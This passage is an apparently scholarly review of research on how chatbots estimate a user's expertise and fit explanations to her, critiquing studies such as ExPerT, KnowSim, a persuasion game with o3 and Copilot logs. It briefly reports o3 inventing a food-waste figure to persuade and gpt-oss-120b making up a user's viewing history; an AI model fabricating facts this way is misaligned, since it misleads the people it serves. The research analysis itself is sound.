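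ExPerT's average error was 0.398 of a level on the five-level scale. The best earlier method in its developers' comparison had an error of 1.162, so they report a reduction of 65.7 per cent. But that earlier method did worse than a program that always answered "novice" would have done. The students rated themselves as novices for 651 of the 1,270 questions, beginners for 245, intermediate for 209, proficient for 120 and experts for 45, so the program's average error would be (245 × 1 + 209 × 2 + 120 × 3 + 45 × 4) / 1,270, or 0.947 of a level. ExPerT's error is less than half of that.

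The improvement can't all be attributed to typing, because the prompt for each question also contained ten of the same student's other questions with the student's own ratings. GPT-4.1 had instructions to work out the student's usual level from these examples first, then move it up or down by at most one level in most cases. When it classified the accounting student as a novice, its explanation listed the student's earlier questions first and the backspaces later.

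The fair comparison would therefore be with a program that repeats the rating a student usually gave on that topic. The developers don't report one, but another of their results suggests that such a program would do well. When they gave GPT-4.1 the raw timing of every key instead of a summary for each word, its error rose only to 0.483. A long list of milliseconds is hard for a language model to interpret, so much of the remaining accuracy probably came from the examples and the wording. ExPerT also did worse when the examples came from other students, as they would for a new user.

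Students who gave themselves higher ratings typed faster and more steadily, with fewer corrections. But typing also varies a lot from person to person, and tiredness, an unfamiliar keyboard or a motor impairment can make someone look ignorant. Real users also often paste text, which the students couldn't do. When the bookkeeper pastes in the browser's error code, there are no keystrokes to analyse, so the method fails where copied jargon is most likely.

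### Were the replies better?

ExPerT also tested whether people liked replies that took their expertise into account. The students' average rating rose from 3.71 to 4.36 out of 5. But for those replies, the chatbot received the level the student reported, not one GPT-4.1 inferred. The gain shows how much the right label might help, as in the experiment where computer experts learned how much a layperson knew before giving advice.

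In a follow-up that did use inferred levels, sixteen of the students returned and rated new replies to 522 of their old questions. The replies scored 3.59 on average when the chatbot was given no information about the student's level, 4.01 when it was given the self-rating, and 3.98 when it was given ExPerT's estimate. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, so ExPerT's estimates seem to have been good enough for this purpose.

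This study also lacks a comparison with a chatbot that ignores differences between individuals. The students had rated themselves as novices for 291 of the 522 questions, or 56 per cent. A chatbot that treated everyone as a novice would have used the right level for all of these, and the extra guidance in the prompt might have improved some other replies too. Satisfaction is also a weak measure of understanding, since a reader can enjoy a simple explanation that leaves out what she needed.

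### Accuracy by reference measure

The reference measures make these three results hard to rank, even though ExPerT's looks by far the best.

| Study | What the model received | Reference measure | Best result | No-information guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kostric and colleagues | One shopping conversation | Knowledge test | 52.4% accuracy; macro-F1 of 0.382 | About 60%; up to about 0.33 |
| Watanabe and Ishimaru | Up to seven years of messages | Self-rating of each term | Error of 21.1 points out of 100 | Not reported |
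| ExPerT | One question, its keystrokes and ten rated examples | Self-rating for each question | Error of 0.398 of a level | 0.947 of a level |

The only study that checked models' estimates against a test found that they were not clearly better than guessing. ExPerT had the clearest success, but it predicted people's self-ratings after seeing how the same people had rated themselves before. It may therefore have learned which students are modest and which are confident. That would reduce its error even if it learned nothing about how much chemistry they know.

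The students' self-ratings did bear some relation to their quiz scores, though. On a nine-question quiz after the tasks, students who had called themselves novices in a topic averaged between 5.1 and 5.8 correct answers, while those who considered themselves proficient or expert averaged more than 7. Some of that knowledge may have come from the chatbot during the session, and few students rated themselves proficient or expert.

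A study could settle this by scoring the same estimates against both test scores and self-ratings. Kostric and colleagues already have both for their shoppers, so they could check whether a model's errors follow what people know or what they say about themselves. The study should also include newer models, since the models that estimated expertise in these three studies all date from 2025 or earlier.

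If a model mostly recovers self-ratings, a chatbot could more simply ask the bookkeeper to rate her own expertise, without recording how she types. Students in the ExPerT experiment chose their level from a list before every question, and replies based on that choice did at least as well as those based on keystrokes and past behaviour.

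## Asking questions and revising the estimate

A student who picks "novice" from a list tells a chatbot roughly what level of explanation she needs, but not which parts of the subject she already knows. To find out, the chatbot can ask her questions about the subject and revise its estimate after each answer. A few well-chosen questions may be enough, because people usually learn some parts of a subject before others.

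### Fifteen steps in four questions

Suppose that fully explaining the bookkeeper's browser warning takes 15 steps, starting with how data on the internet passes through other people's machines and ending with why a browser rejects a certificate that was valid yesterday. Each step depends on the one before, so anyone who understands step 8 also understands steps 1 to 7. The chatbot has to find the first step she doesn't understand. Asking about the steps in order can take up to 15 questions, and takes between eight and nine on average if every starting point is equally likely.

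Starting in the middle is much faster. If she understands step 8, the chatbot can skip asking about the seven steps before it, and if she doesn't, it can skip the seven after it. The first step she doesn't understand could be any of the 15, or she may understand them all, which makes 16 possibilities. Each question halves them, so four questions leave only one. If she understands exactly the first ten steps, she will pass a check on step 8, fail on 12, pass on 10 and fail on 11, and the explanation should start at step 11.

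This works only if her answers reflect what she knows. With the slip and guess probabilities from Maya's example (0.1 and 0.2), the chance that all four answers do is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 52 per cent. If the checks are true-or-false questions, the probability of a lucky guess rises to a half and that chance drops to 20 per cent. Asking in order is no safer, because she would have to pass ten checks without a slip and then fail the eleventh, and the chance of that is only 28 per cent even with the lower guess rate.

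Some errors matter more than others. If she slips on step 8 but answers the other checks correctly, the chatbot will start at step 8 and repeat three steps she already understands. If she guesses right on step 12, it will start at step 13 and skip two steps she needs. A better system would keep a probability for each of the 16 possibilities, update them all after every answer, and ask a second question about any step where a lucky guess would do the most harm.

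Gaps in knowledge are a bigger problem. If the bookkeeper knows the first ten steps except step 3, the four checks will miss the gap, because none of them is about step 3. If the steps didn't depend on each other, there would be 32,768 combinations of known and unknown steps, and four yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 16. A simple check can also miss a misconception. The bookkeeper will correctly agree that the padlock means the connection is encrypted, but she also thinks it means the shop is honest. The chatbot won't find this out unless it asks what else she thinks the padlock means.

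### A game that rewards asking

None of this helps unless the model chooses to ask. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's reasoning model o3 would ask questions in a game of persuasion. A persuader and a target discuss three policy proposals, for instance on regulating AI. Each proposal may raise, lower or leave unchanged each of three things, such as safety, the speed of development and public trust, so there are nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine, but the target doesn't know four of them.

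In a typical game, the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A, but the target prefers C. Two of the four facts the target lacks would persuade it to choose A, but learning all four would lead it to choose B. The persuader therefore has to disclose only the right facts, which depend on what the target already knows and values. The persuader can see this information on the screen in one version of the game but has to find it out in the other.

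In the first experiment, the target was a program that always chose the proposal that best fitted its assigned values, given the facts it had. It truthfully answered questions about those facts and values but volunteered nothing, and rhetoric had no effect on it. o3 won 65 per cent of its games when this information was on the screen and 6 per cent when it was hidden. The 124 human participants won 22 per cent and 29 per cent respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. Some participants never won, while a minority won every game.

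The no-information guess here is a persuader that discloses facts at random. It does best with six random draws from the nine facts, allowing repeats, which wins with probability

(7/9)⁶ × [1 − 2(6/7)⁶ + (5/7)⁶] ≈ 0.075

The first factor is the chance that none of the six draws is either of the two facts that would spoil the result. The part in brackets is the chance that the draws, which then all come from the other seven facts, include both of the needed ones. Moore and colleagues rounded the product up to 10 per cent for the first experiment, and o3's 6 per cent did not differ significantly from that.

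o3 did ask questions, but it asked fewer than people did and disclosed much more. In the hidden version it averaged 4.7 questions and 5.3 disclosed facts per game, while people averaged 6.1 questions and 2.5 facts. It also often asked too late. In one game, o3 spent its first three messages praising a proposal because it would speed up AI development and increase public trust. Only in the fourth did it ask whether the target wanted those things. The target disliked both, and o3 could not take the facts back.

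### Using answers and asking for them

The 65 per cent shows that o3 could often work out what to disclose once it knew what the target knew and valued. An earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), gives more detail on why models do badly when they have to find this out. It tested o1-preview and four other models. o1-preview won 78 per cent of games when it was shown what the target knew and valued, but did 11 percentage points worse than people when this was hidden. People asked about everything the target knew and valued in about 40 per cent of games, while no model did so in more than 23 per cent.

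The researchers then changed the hidden version to encourage the persuader to ask questions. A hint that it might want to ask about the target's preferences did not help o1-preview win more often. The model's success rate rose from about 20 to 60 per cent when the prompt included an example of a well-played game, and to 80 per cent when the model had to choose explicitly on every turn between asking and disclosing. That was about as high as its rate with the information on the screen. Each variant had only 20 games, so the true rates could easily be 20 points lower, but the gain is large enough to suggest that o1-preview could use the answers but seldom chose to ask for them.

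That explanation doesn't fit every model. GPT-4o and two Llama models also asked more questions in these variants, in some cases covering everything the target knew and valued in every game, but they didn't win more often. They seem to have also had trouble using the answers.

Moore and colleagues offer a more ambitious explanation. They think people understand that beliefs and desires cause behaviour, and so see why they need to find out what others believe and want, while o3 relies on learned associations between situations and successful moves. But Moore and colleagues accept that the model may instead have limited planning or working memory, or be used to partners who volunteer information. The forced-choice result favours a narrower explanation, at least for o1-preview. If the model had lacked any understanding of why the target's beliefs matter, giving it two options to choose from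 would probably not have raised its score so much.

### Persuading people without asking

In the second experiment, people replaced the program as targets. Each person received a set of values to act on and earned a bonus for choosing the proposal that best served those values. In the third, targets used their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The table shows how often each persuader won and, for the hidden version, how many questions it asked and facts it disclosed per game.

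| Target | Persuader | Won, hidden | Won, on screen | Questions | Facts disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Program | People | 29% | 22% | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| Person, assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| Person, assigned values | People | 34% | 35% | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Person, own values | o3 | 43% | 94% | 0.6 | 5.1 |
| Person, own values | People | 37% | 54% | 1.3 | 2.6 |

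With human targets, o3 had the higher success rate throughout, but its lead was statistically significant only when the information was on the screen. The samples were small because the researchers excluded every game in which the target's first choice did not fit their values. They kept 184 of 413 games in the second experiment and 146 of 422 in the third, and the 94 per cent comes from 18 games. When they included the excluded games, o3's lead in the hidden version of the third experiment also became significant.

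o3 hardly asked human targets anything, and the facts it disclosed would rarely have been enough without other kinds of persuasion. In the hidden games of the second experiment, the same disclosures would have won over the program only 2 per cent of the time. People often volunteered what they knew or wanted, and when two proposals suited them equally well, they could oblige the persuader, whereas the program always kept its earlier choice. o3 also brought in arguments of its own. In a game about school lunches, it claimed that a bigger menu would bring 15 to 20 per cent food waste, a figure the game had not supplied.

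A conversation can therefore go well even if the model has learned very little about the other person, which is a reason to distrust satisfaction ratings as evidence that a chatbot has judged its user's knowledge correctly. But failing to ask does more harm in the game than in an explanation. A persuader who discloses one fact too many may lose, while the bookkeeper can usually skip a sentence she didn't need. She will also volunteer some of what she knows, as the human targets did. The chatbot still has to ask about the padlock, because she doesn't know that she is wrong about it and so won't mention it.

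### Newer models

o3 dates from April 2025, and there seem to be no published results for newer models on the hidden version of this game. The closest test is by Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*. Models had to give characters particular beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms. To make Liam wrongly believe that Ava is in the break room, for example, a model could let him see her there, send him out, and then move her.

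GPT-5 completed about 80 per cent of the 600 tasks and was the only one of the six models to outperform the human participants. On tasks that involved false beliefs, it did about as well when it had to act as when it answered questions about the same situations, so the gap between identifying a belief and acting on it may be closing for some kinds of task. But the characters knew only what they had witnessed, and the model controlled what they witnessed, so it never had to ask what they knew. GPT-5's result is therefore best compared with o3's 65 per cent when the information was on the screen. It doesn't show whether GPT-5 would have asked the right questions if the information had been hidden.

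### Dropping a wrong label

A model may also start with a wrong estimate that someone else gave it. Suppose the hosting company's chatbot has a *system prompt* (instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's first message) that describes the customers as web developers. The bookkeeper's messages soon suggest that she isn't one, and the chatbot ought to notice.

Saskia Koch and her colleagues at Radboud University had autistic and non-autistic participants play an online game in which they moved about a board to show a partner where a hidden target was. The researchers told them that the partner was a child or an adult, but it was always the same adult. At first, both groups moved more slowly and with more emphasis for the supposed child. The non-autistic participants gradually stopped doing this as the partner's behaviour failed to match what they had been told, but the autistic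 participants did not.

In 2026, a researcher adapted the idea for language models. For example, a system prompt would describe the user as a young child, but the user would write like an adult and never mention age. The models almost never changed their style in a word-guessing game, but the results were more mixed in ordinary conversations. Llama 3.3 70B mostly kept responding to the user as the system prompt described them. DeepSeek v4 Pro sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the user was clearly an adult with a complicated financial decision to make, but then explained the options in terms suited to a child.

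It isn't clear that this was a mistake, because the system prompt had told the model to be a helper for young children, and developers train models to follow such instructions. When the prompt didn't describe the user, DeepSeek could infer from the conversation that it was probably talking to a child. DeepSeek more readily dropped wrong labels about expertise, such as a description of the user as a cardiologist. But users in those conversations tended to ask for simpler or more advanced material, and a model can comply with such a request without revising its estimate of the person.

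When Llama was also told to adapt to the user's needs and level, its average rating for adaptation fell from 5 to 4.25 on a scale from 1 to 9. These ratings are weak evidence, because each of the 16 conversations ran only once per setting, DeepSeek completed only seven, and the language models rating them sometimes gave credit for obeying an explicit request. A clearer test would present the label as a possibly outdated fact about the user instead of an instruction about how to behave.

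*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research on AI tutors, argues that an estimate should be judged by whether it changes what the tutor does next. DeepSeek failed by that standard when it correctly recognised that a user was an adult but kept talking to them as if they were a child.

### Simulated users who learn

Testing whether assistants keep their estimates up to date is expensive because a person's knowledge changes during the conversation and no two conversations are alike. *KNOWSIM* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the person with a language model and uses a program to track what this simulated user knows. The program divides a topic into small concepts and records how they depend on each other. For each concept, the simulated user is at one of four levels: unaware, struggling, partial understanding or knowing it well.

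The program updates these levels after every message from the assistant. A clear explanation raises a concept by one level, while a brief mention only moves it from unaware to struggling. No concept can rise above a ceiling set by the concepts it depends on, and a message that brings up too many unfamiliar concepts at once teaches less. A simulated bookkeeper who doesn't know what a certificate is would gain little from a good paragraph on certificate authorities. KnowSim scores the assistant on how many levels the user gains, how much of its explanations the user can absorb, and how often it overloads the user.

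The researchers compared KnowSim with 705 sessions in which people of known ability talked to AI assistants about competition mathematics or specialist questions. The sessions differed in the assistant's model or teaching style. For each pair of models or styles, the researchers checked whether simulated users and people favoured the same one, excluding pairs between which people showed little difference. Simulated users and people agreed 73 per cent of the time in mathematics and 74 per cent on the specialist questions, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. For novices, they agreed on 23 of 25 comparisons, but for intermediate users in mathematics, agreement was no better than chance.

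KnowSim's main innovation, a knowledge state that changes during the conversation, has not yet shown a clear advantage in realism. The only measure that all the simulators share is agreement with people's ratings of interaction quality. KnowSim agreed with people in 17 of 22 comparisons (77 per cent), and a simpler simulator with a fixed knowledge profile agreed in 16 (73 per cent).

Lee and colleagues used KnowSim to test nine assistants and found that the best one depended on the user's level. DeepSeek V4 taught simulated novices the most but overloaded them more than most others. Gemini 3.1 Pro overloaded novices the least and did best overall with advanced users. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best average rank across levels. For novices, 65 per cent of the concepts explained were wasted because the user lacked the groundwork or was overloaded. Advanced users already knew 89 per cent of the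 concepts explained to them.

Advanced users started out knowing nearly everything relevant and gained less than one level in total on average. Almost any full answer would repeat things they knew, so the figure for them is not as bad as it looks. The wasted explanations for novices are more worrying, because novices had plenty left to learn and because KnowSim agreed best with people at that level.

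A simulated user can't show whether an assistant can work out what a real person knows. KnowSim draws each user's starting knowledge at random, based on the user's level and the order in which concepts build on each other. Real people have stranger gaps, like the missing step 3, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that estimating an individual's starting state from open conversation remains difficult. KnowSim's users also never forget, get bored or get frustrated. None of the four levels represents a firm wrong belief, so an assistant would get no credit for discovering what the bookkeeper thinks about the padlock. A language model also writes the user's messages, and models often reveal knowledge that the person they are playing shouldn't have.

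### Choosing the next question

Computerised exams have long used item response theory to choose each question based on how well the person has done so far. A question reveals most about someone's ability when she has an even chance of getting it right, which is also why the search through 15 steps starts in the middle. Wu and Lu (2025) applied the theory to chatbots in *Ask Good Questions for Large Language Models*. Their system estimates a user's ability on each concept in a field and uses the estimates to suggest questions that guide her towards what she should find out next.

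To choose the material for a question, the system compares the user's ability θ with the difficulty b of each candidate text and gives the text a score of

S = exp(−(|θ − b| − 1)²)

The score is highest when ability and difficulty are one point apart, the gap at which Wu and Lu found that estimated knowledge grew fastest. A question one point above the user's ability makes sense for teaching, which aims to challenge her a little, but a question at her own level would reveal slightly more about what she knows. The formula also gives the same score to a text one point below her ability, which would hardly challenge her.

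The more serious problem is that the system assumes the user has learned whatever the chatbot has just told her. After each reply from the chatbot, a language model lists the concepts in the reply, and the system adds an imaginary correct answer from the user for each one. If the bookkeeper understands none of an explanation of certificate expiry, the system still raises its estimate of how much she knows about it. KnowSim at least allows for explanations that the user doesn't understand.

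Wu and Lu tested the system on methods for extracting more oil from old wells. After 20 rounds of conversation, it scored 100 per cent on questions about the subject. A standard step-by-step prompt with examples scored 41.1 per cent, and a plain prompt scored 23.9 per cent, about the same as random guessing on four-option questions. Human experts still did better over the whole conversation, averaging 72.0 per cent against the system's 48.8.

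But a language model answered these questions using the text of the conversation, so the scores measure how much relevant information the conversation contained, not what any person learned from it. The system also drew its material from the same collection that supplied the test questions, which gave it an advantage over the plain prompt.

To find out whether asking helps, researchers could let a model ask a real person four questions, then have it predict her answers on a separate test. Comparing those predictions with ones the model makes without asking would show how much it learned from her answers. The researchers could also give the model her answers to four random questions, to see whether it is good at choosing what to ask.

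## Explanations fitted to the reader

Inferring what a reader knows and writing an explanation that suits her are separate skills. If a hosting company's prompt tells its chatbot that the reader is a bookkeeper who has never heard of certificate expiry, the chatbot only has to write for that reader. If the chatbot has only her two-line message about a browser warning, it also has to infer what she knows, and a bad reply could come from failing at either task.

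Most experiments on fitting explanations to readers name the audience in the prompt, usually by level of schooling or profession. They therefore test how well a language model writes for a stated audience, not whether it can infer what a reader knows. The computer experts in the helpdesk study by Nückles, Wittwer and Renkl also received information about their reader, but it described how much one particular layperson knew.

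### Answers for three levels of schooling

In *ELI-Why*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 answer questions such as why leaves change colour in autumn. It wrote one answer for adults with only an elementary school education, one for those who had finished high school and one for those with a graduate degree. For 400 questions, three people playing the part of a teacher judged which level each answer suited, without knowing the intended level, and the majority decided.

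The raters matched GPT-4's answers to the intended level about 50 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choice among three levels. They placed most answers at high-school level, including many that GPT-4 had written for the other two groups. The researchers also collected answers to 40 of the questions from websites, and the raters matched 79 per cent of those to the intended level.

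That comparison favours the websites. The researchers looked for graduate-level answers in journals and research papers, and for elementary ones on a forum called "Explain Like I'm Five", so raters may have recognised the kind of source. Still, the 79 per cent shows that raters can tell the levels apart when the texts differ clearly, so rater error alone doesn't explain GPT-4's low score.

Joshi and colleagues also measured how hard the answers were to read. One of their measures was the Flesch reading-ease score, which is higher for easier texts:

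206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

| Model | Elementary | High school | Graduate | No level named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 53.8 | 45.5 | 34.7 | 41.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.9 | 46.4 | 34.6 | 33.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 57.6 | 42.4 | 30.7 | 33.8 |
| DeepSeek R1, 8B version | 34.4 | 34.6 | 31.0 | 30.9 |

Scores in the 50s on this scale usually indicate text suited to the last years of high school, and scores in the 30s or 40s indicate text suited to college students. GPT-4's answers for elementary students were therefore still too hard for them. Joshi and colleagues go further and call the answers for different levels indistinguishable in grade level, which seems too strong for three of the four models. GPT-4's scores had a standard deviation of about 14 points at each level. If they follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen elementary answer would be easier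 to read than a randomly chosen graduate answer about 82 per cent of the time, but easier than a randomly chosen high-school answer only about 66 per cent of the time.

GPT-4 adjusted mostly through its choice of words. Its average sentence grew only from 18.4 words at elementary level to 20.0 at graduate level, which accounts for less than two points of the 19-point readability gap between the two levels. The rest comes from longer words, with about one extra syllable in every five words.

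The formula uses only the length of words and sentences, so it can't measure whether a text suits what someone knows. It counts "certificate", which has four syllables, as hard even for an engineer who renews certificates every week, and it counts "root" as easy even for the bookkeeper, who doesn't know what a root authority is. Still, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) found that the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, a close relative of this formula, is the most popular measure of readability in research on plain-language summaries.

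Readability formulas and readers can also give quite different impressions of models' writing. In *Not too long do read* (2025), language models' very short summaries of scientific papers scored as harder to read than researchers' own summaries, and even than the papers' abstracts, on all seven formulas tested. But in *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers from other scientific fields preferred a model's simplified version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments. The simplified versions did lose some precision, for example by replacing "NP-hard" with a generic phrase. The two studies used different texts and instructions, so they don't contradict each other.

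### Whether the reader learned anything new

In their second study, Joshi and colleagues asked adults with different levels of education about their own needs. Each person read an answer and said whether it introduced a concept they hadn't known. If it didn't, they received the answer written for the next level up. If it did, they said whether the new concept connected to something they already knew, and if not, they received the answer for the next level down. An answer counted as informative only if it introduced a new concept that the reader could connect to something they knew.

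The website answers were informative about 20 per cent more often than GPT-4's, in relative terms, although this study used only GPT-4 answers that raters had matched to the right level. GPT-4 did worst with physics graduates, for whom its graduate-level answer was informative on 19 per cent of the questions. Some of that must be due to the questions, since a physicist may already know why the sky is blue. The study also relied on people's own reports and didn't test what they had understood.

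Education is a rough guide to what someone knows about a topic. A lawyer with a graduate degree may know less about cell biology than a teenager studying it at school. *Know Your Audience* (2024) compared simple and complex machine-written summaries among readers whose familiarity with the topic was rated from 1 to 5. Readers at the bottom of the scale found the simplest version much easier to understand than the most complex one. At level 3 and above, the difference was not significant. Simplifying therefore helps most when the reader is new to the topic, and a chatbot can't infer that from the reader's degree.

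### Biologists, game developers and philosophers

Besides naming a group in the prompt, researchers can use *activation steering*, which changes a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent text inside it, while it writes. In *Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation*, Fichtel, Prange and Wachsmuth (2026) used this method to fit explanations to eleven groups, including biologists, game developers and philosophers.

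They first had a model describe answers that people had written on each group's question-and-answer forum. This produced a list of typical attributes, such as including code snippets or understanding game development. For each important attribute, they recorded the activations for a statement of it ("You include code snippets") and for its negation, and subtracted one from the other. A weighted sum of these differences gave a steering vector for the group, which they added to the activations in three layers of the model:

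new activation = original activation + λ × steering vector

The number λ sets how strongly the vector affects the text. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, wrote explanations in answer to 50 general questions. Nine experts, three each from biology, game development and philosophy, rated the explanations for their own field on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Method | Fits the group | Plausible | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
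| Group named in the prompt | 3.12 | 4.56 | 4.03 |
| Earlier steering method | 3.46 | 2.75 | 2.70 |
| New steering method, with attributes also in the prompt | 4.17 | 3.87 | 3.64 |

The new method made explanations fit the group better, but the experts found them less plausible and no more helpful. Fichtel and colleagues found the same trade-off with automatic measures. A classifier estimated the probability that each explanation was meant for the intended group. The average was 0.128 when the prompt named the group, barely above the 0.09 expected by chance among eleven groups. It rose to 0.442 with the new method, but a score for how many of the stated facts a reference source supports fell from 0.322 to 0.225.

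The example of explaining DNA to game developers shows how a better fit can make an explanation worse. When the prompt named the group, the model explained the four bases and how cells make proteins, then added a sentence about using DNA in games. With the new method, it compared DNA to a game's code and genes to functions, but did not mention bases or proteins. The earlier steering method mostly produced computer code. The fact that someone develops games can help a model choose comparisons she will recognise, but it is very little evidence of what she knows about DNA, which is what should decide the content.

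It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from steering, because the experts never rated explanations from a prompt that listed the attributes without steering. In the automatic tests of Llama 3.1 8B, listing them in the prompt raised the classifier's estimate from 0.217 to 0.410. Steering raised it slightly further, to 0.448, but lowered the factual score from 0.258 to 0.215. So for that model, describing the reader more fully in the prompt produced most of the gain in the classifier's estimate, and larger models may not need steering.

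### Guessing whom an explanation was for

Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Prompt*, tested whether readers could recognise the intended audience. Gemini 2.5 Pro explained work plans for teams of robots and people to an AI expert, a specialist in finance or administration, or a non-expert. Five computer scientists then read 72 explanations and guessed the audience of each, or said they were unsure. They were right 49.8 per cent of the time for plans on a construction site and 62.4 per cent for plans on a farm, compared with 33.3 per cent for random choice among the three audiences. (The figures for individual audiences average about 45 and 57 per cent, perhaps because of how the researchers counted the unsure answers.)

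The raters did worst on explanations for non-experts, recognising 36.7 per cent of them for construction and only 23.3 per cent for farming. But the researchers had combined every audience with every tone, level of detail and format, so half of the prompts for non-experts asked for a precise, technical and formal tone. Raters had good reason to think the resulting explanations were meant for AI experts. The experiment shows that these instructions can hide the intended audience, but not how well Gemini would write for a non-expert if it chose its own tone.

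Readers may not consider an explanation detailed even when the model was prompted to make it so. In a separate survey about the construction plans, Vázquez and colleagues gave 19 people an explanation that Gemini had been told to make highly detailed, and 12 of them described it as a summary.

Other material in the prompt can affect how easy an explanation is to read more than a description of the reader does. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-120b explain film recommendations using 18 different prompts. Some described the user as an occasional viewer who doesn't know how recommendations work, some as a person familiar with the basics of machine learning, and some didn't describe the user at all. The model adjusted its vocabulary, avoiding jargon for the occasional viewer and mentioning algorithms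 to the more knowledgeable one. But describing the user changed the reading-ease score less than adding a technical description of the recommendation system did. If that holds more widely, including a technical manual in a chatbot's input could change the difficulty of its reply more than telling it that the reader is a bookkeeper.

### Ratings and what people learn

Wardatzky and colleagues also asked 216 people to rate explanations from five of the prompts. The highest-rated prompt contained a description of an occasional viewer and an instruction to make the system more transparent, but not the films the user had watched or the reason the system had recommended the film. Without this information, the model made up the user's viewing history or tastes. These explanations averaged 3.63 out of 5, while one-sentence explanations based on the system's actual reason averaged 3.12.

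Longer explanations got higher ratings (rank correlation 0.46), and so did explanations that were harder to read by the Flesch score (0.31). Fourteen language models rated the same explanations, and their ratings followed a similar pattern but favored harder texts more strongly. A high rating may therefore reflect how thorough an explanation seems, even if the explanation is false or too difficult.

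Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tested whether highly rated explanations teach people anything. Participants had to find a faulty component in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. As in the search through the bookkeeper's 15 steps, the best test splits the remaining possibilities in half. The researchers scored each choice by the information it would provide:

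H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of possible faults in the smaller of the two groups. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four scores 1, a split of two and six scores 0.81, and a split of one and seven scores 0.54. (The researchers rescaled the scores where no test could split the faults evenly, so that the best available choice always scored 1.)

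A program learned the strategy from examples, and several language models turned it into explanations. Three language model judges rated these above explanations from a single model prompted directly. On two other tasks, the judges rated explanations made the same way above hand-made ones that had successfully taught people in earlier studies. The researchers still had to check the top-rated explanations, because some high-scoring ones ignored the circuit's structure.

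Of the 144 participants in the analysis, 40 practised without an explanation, 62 received the models' explanations and 42 received short ones written by experts. All saw feedback on their practice answers. The three groups did not differ significantly on circuits or on two related tasks, finding a blockage in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list.

The short expert explanations seemed to help the 56 participants who had started well. On circuits, those who read them scored about one standard deviation higher than those who had practised alone, and nearly as far above those who had read the models' explanations. Ai and colleagues think the models' longer texts took more effort to process than the task required. This is plausible, but the analysis was exploratory and averaged about 19 people per group, so it needs repeating. Everyone in a group also read the same text, so the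 experiment is evidence about whether ratings predict learning, not about whether models can fit an explanation to one person.

Readers' ratings, like the students' satisfaction scores in the ExPerT study, are weak evidence that an explanation fits them, because readers judge it using the knowledge they have. The bookkeeper might give a clear reply about certificate expiry top marks without noticing that it doesn't address her belief about the padlock. An expert rating the same reply for her could notice the omission, but may misjudge which words she will understand.

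### An order taken from the reader's own history

*Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) tested whether changing the order of information in explanations of recommendations helped people understand them, and whether the benefit depended on using the right person's data. People answered 86.5 per cent of the comprehension questions correctly when the order was based on their own history, 66.0 per cent when it was based on a donor's history, and 63.9 per cent when it was based on the whole population.

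The population order is the no-information guess here, and using the donor's history did hardly better. This rules out the possibility that any personal-looking order would have helped. Experiments that compare personalised text only with generic text can't rule that out. A version that used a language model and a profile of the reader reached 73.0 per cent, less than half of the possible gain. These results concern which order suits a reader, not what she already knows. The same design would work for knowledge if researchers gave some readers an explanation fitted to someone else's test answers.

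### Real conversations with Copilot

Outside experiments, chatbots often have no description of the reader. Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Right Language*, studied 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from June 2024. GPT-4-Turbo rated each user's expertise on the topic, from novice to expert, based on the user's side of the conversation. It also rated the expertise shown in Copilot's replies and, separately, estimated the expertise of the person they seemed to be written for.

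GPT-4-Turbo labelled 63.9 per cent of the users as novices, but rated Copilot's replies as proficient or expert in 77 per cent of the conversations. The replies weren't necessarily too hard, because the instructions described an expert as someone who states accurate facts, gives relevant examples and cites good sources. A simple and accurate answer for a child could therefore be rated expert.

Judging by GPT-4-Turbo's labels, Copilot's replies seemed to address someone more expert than the actual user in 57.4 per cent of the conversations, and someone less expert in only 4.2 per cent. Overestimating users this often would fit the curse of knowledge and help explain why simulated novices in KnowSim failed to absorb most of what assistants explained. But Copilot could also appear to have misjudged a user because GPT-4-Turbo mislabelled the expertise of either the user or the intended reader.

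The check on these labels was weak. Three of the researchers each labelled 50 conversations as beginner, intermediate or expert, because they found five levels too hard to tell apart. Their labels matched those from a three-level version of the classifier at least 70 per cent of the time. If that version merged the two lowest levels, it would have labelled about 76 per cent of users as beginners, and someone who answered "beginner" every time would have matched it about as often as the researchers did.

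Palta and colleagues then compared the labels with users' satisfaction, which a model also estimated from the conversation. Satisfaction was lower when the user had more expertise than the replies showed, and this gap accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in satisfaction. The correlation was stronger for complex tasks (−0.29) than for simple ones (−0.04). Users at every level, including novices, tended to be more satisfied with expert replies, but novices and beginners wrote more when the replies were closer to their own level.

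These are correlations, so they don't show that pitching a reply too low makes users unhappy. A vague or mistaken reply would probably get a low label for expertise and also annoy the user, even if Copilot had judged the user's level perfectly. Palta and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest experiments that vary the level of the replies. The satisfaction estimates also don't show whether novices understood the expert replies they apparently liked.

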